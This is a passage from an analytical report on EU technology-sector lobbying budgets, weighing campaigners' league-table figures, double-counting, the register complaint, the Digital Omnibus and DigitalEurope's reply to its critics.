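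The groups also removed entries from the league tables if they seemed implausibly high, including 16 of 189 in 2026. None of the 16 organisations had a Brussels office or a Parliament access badge, and most had rarely or never met the Commission. DigitalEurope has both an office and badges, so it would pass this test. The groups cannot make a similar correction for organisations that declare too little, because they do not know the true costs.

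The 2026 table covers registrants that now declare lobbying costs of €1 million or more. Their combined costs have risen by 49% since 2020, but this probably overstates the growth of large lobbying budgets as a whole, because a company that declared €2 million in 2020 and €500,000 in 2026 would be left out of both years' totals.

### How much of the growth comes from new registrants

The technology total rose by €38 million between 2023 and October 2025, partly because of new registrants. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) mentions the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI as recent arrivals in Brussels.

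Their share is uncertain because the sources give different figures for the number of registrants in 2023. The groups' announcement that year gave 651, which means a net increase of 82 by October 2025. However, an article published by Cuba's Ministry of Communications quotes the October 2025 study as giving 565 for two years earlier, an increase of 168. The groups may have changed which organisations they count as digital.

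The contribution of new registrants to the growth can be roughly estimated. The ten largest spenders declared €40 million of the €113 million in 2023, so the other 641 averaged about €114,000 each. If 82 additional registrants each declared that much, they would account for €9 million of the growth, or a quarter. With the lower starting number, the same calculation gives €22 million, or 58%. Established lobbyists therefore probably account for between two-fifths and three-quarters of the rise. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and DigitalEurope alone declared about €9.5 million more than in 2023.

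Some of that increase reflects better reporting. Kroet (2024), in *Amazon's EU lobbying spend hits €5M*, reports that Amazon raised its declared costs for 2023 from €2.75 million to €5 million after NGOs complained. The correction accounts for more than half of Amazon's apparent growth in spending between the two studies, and about 6% of the sector's.

Most of the growth in declared costs appears to be real, judging by staff numbers. The sector's lobbyists rose by 27%, from 699 to 890 full-time equivalents, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*, while declared costs rose by 34%. If registrants had only revised their estimates or paid higher salaries, the number of lobbyists would not have grown nearly as fast.

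New registrants explain very little of the growth in lobbying budgets among the largest spenders in the technology sector. LobbyControl found no more technology registrants with budgets above €1 million in 2026 than in 2020, but their combined budgets had grown by €26.74 million.

### How much money the totals count twice

Because membership fees can appear in two entries, the groups' totals count some money twice. The league tables exclude consultancies and law firms to avoid double-counting, but include trade associations. In the 2025 briefing, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cite Nestlé's many association memberships as one reason to doubt its low figure.

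The overlap is small for DigitalEurope. Its declared lobbying costs equal about 21% to 48% of its total spending. If members declare the same share of a fee of roughly €54,000, each adds between €11,000 and €26,000 to its entry. For all 120 corporate members, the total is between €1.4 million and €3.1 million, at most about 2% of the €151 million. The actual overlap is probably lower, since some members may not be registered or may fall outside the technology sector.

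Double-counting has an even smaller effect on the total for the ten largest technology spenders. If all nine companies in that group belonged to DigitalEurope, the €49 million total would include less than €250,000 of its fees twice. Other associations add to the overlap, particularly for companies that belong to many of them. But double-counting would explain the growth only if the duplicated share had risen sharply, and there is no sign of that in the figures.

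### The complaint to the register's secretariat

The groups have complained about the register's data before. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Complaint to EU lobby transparency register* (2022) objected to hundreds of implausible entries. After the first league table in February 2025, the groups reported 28 organisations they suspected of declaring too much or too little.

The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending* reports that when the secretariat investigated, seventeen organisations updated their entries, four confirmed that their information was correct, and the secretariat removed seven. The groups put the resulting changes at €47.745 million.

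Almost all of that money was removed from the register. Organisations reduced their declared costs by €23.145 million, and deleted entries accounted for another €22.15 million. Increases came to only €2.45 million, including €850,000 from Nestlé and €600,000 from the fertiliser company Yara. The groups nevertheless consider under-reporting the more serious problem. They could still be right, because an unknown organisation claiming to spend millions is easier to spot than a well-known one leaving out part of its costs.

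DigitalEurope was probably not among the 28. The groups' briefing and The Brussels Times name 12 organisations suspected of declaring too much and seven suspected of declaring too little. DigitalEurope is not one of them, but about nine remain unidentified. The complaint cannot be used to confirm DigitalEurope's figure, because the secretariat examined only the organisations that the groups had reported.

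### From spending to influence

*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, 2026) compares the Digital Omnibus with the lobbying positions of large technology companies and their associations. It concludes that the Commission adopted key industry messages on data protection and AI, and links this to the sector's record lobbying budget.

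Registrants probably spent most of the €151 million in 2024, well before the Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, which weakens the link between the two. Earlier lobbying could have helped put simplification on the agenda, but the total is a poor measure of what companies spent while officials were drafting the text. Legislation also leads companies to spend more on lobbying, and the 2025 league table's briefing describes the ranking as a reflection of recent lobbying battles.

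The similarities between the texts are better evidence, but the Commission may have taken an idea from a lobbying paper, or both may have taken it from another source. Mario Draghi's September 2024 report on European competitiveness had already criticised the GDPR and the AI Act. The campaigners would reply that Draghi's report was not independent of industry, since they say he worked closely with corporate lobby groups while civil society had little access to him.

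A stronger test would also count the requests that the Commission rejected and compare the omnibus with papers from NGOs, small businesses and national governments. Companies did not get everything they wanted. LobbyControl quotes a later paper in which Meta complains that the omnibus "falls significantly short" and calls for a complete overhaul of the EU's digital rules.

Companies had far more opportunity than civil society to influence the drafting of the omnibus. LobbyControl counted 138 attendees at five Commission workshops on it, of which 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations. These figures do not show which proposals came from the workshops or what DigitalEurope contributed. LobbyControl names CCIA and DOT Europe, not DigitalEurope, as examples of associations whose demands the omnibus closely matches.

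### DigitalEurope's answer

The Business and Human Rights Centre, which publishes companies' responses to such allegations, invited DigitalEurope and seven other companies and associations to reply to the January analysis. In February 2026 DigitalEurope rejected the "recurring characterisation" that it represents only or primarily large technology companies. It said such companies were a small part of a membership that includes manufacturing, healthcare, energy and cybersecurity, and that each member had one vote.

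This is plausible by number of members. Even if all nine companies among the ten largest technology spenders were members, they would make up only 7.5% of the 120 corporate members. If corporate members paid equal fees, these nine would provide about 5% of DigitalEurope's income, not counting any sponsorship. DigitalEurope also says it represents more than 56,000 businesses, but nearly all of them must belong through its national associations, so the number is weak evidence of who takes part in its work.

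In a US lobbying report a month before the reply, Vivid Strategies, the firm DigitalEurope had hired there, described the association differently, as "representing leading US and EU technology companies". Each had reason to choose its emphasis: Vivid Strategies wanted members that American officials would recognise, and DigitalEurope was answering critics when it emphasised manufacturers. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an association with a broad membership can still include many of the largest technology companies.

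One vote per member prevents a few large companies from outvoting everyone else, but their larger staffs still give them an advantage when members seek consensus. A large company may also have a say through the national associations it belongs to. But to support their description of DigitalEurope as a vehicle for large technology companies, the campaigners would need examples of positions that those companies wanted and other members opposed or had no interest in, because membership alone does not show this.

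DigitalEurope had given another answer in October 2025, after the study that ranked it seventh. Its Director General, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, told The Brussels Times that its growth came from the digitalisation of industries such as manufacturing, defence, healthcare and finance. The increase of roughly €1.25 million in its declared lobbying costs equals about 23 full memberships at the 2025 fee. Comparing its 2023 and 2025 membership lists would show how many companies joined from each industry. New members from manufacturing would support her explanation, but would not show whose interests the additional lobbying served.

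DigitalEurope's reply confirms that it sought changes to the AI Act, the Data Act, the GDPR and the rules on electronic privacy, the same four areas in which the campaigners object to the Commission's plans. DigitalEurope says its proposals on anonymisation and "legitimate interest", a legal ground for using personal data without consent, would clarify the GDPR without removing core safeguards. Depending on the wording, a clarification could still reduce people's protection by allowing companies to process data that they currently may not, even if the law's general principles stayed the same.

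DigitalEurope's position on the AI Act is weak evidence that it speaks only for large technology companies. Makers of machinery and medical devices have their own reasons to want the rules for high-risk AI delayed, because those rules can apply to their products. The campaigners' description better fits DigitalEurope's position on the planned Digital Fairness Act, which would probably affect social media platforms much more than machinery makers. DigitalEurope argues that existing law already covers many of the practices cited to justify the act, and denies that calling for restraint weakens human rights. Its opposition could still reflect a general preference for fewer new rules, which manufacturers may share.
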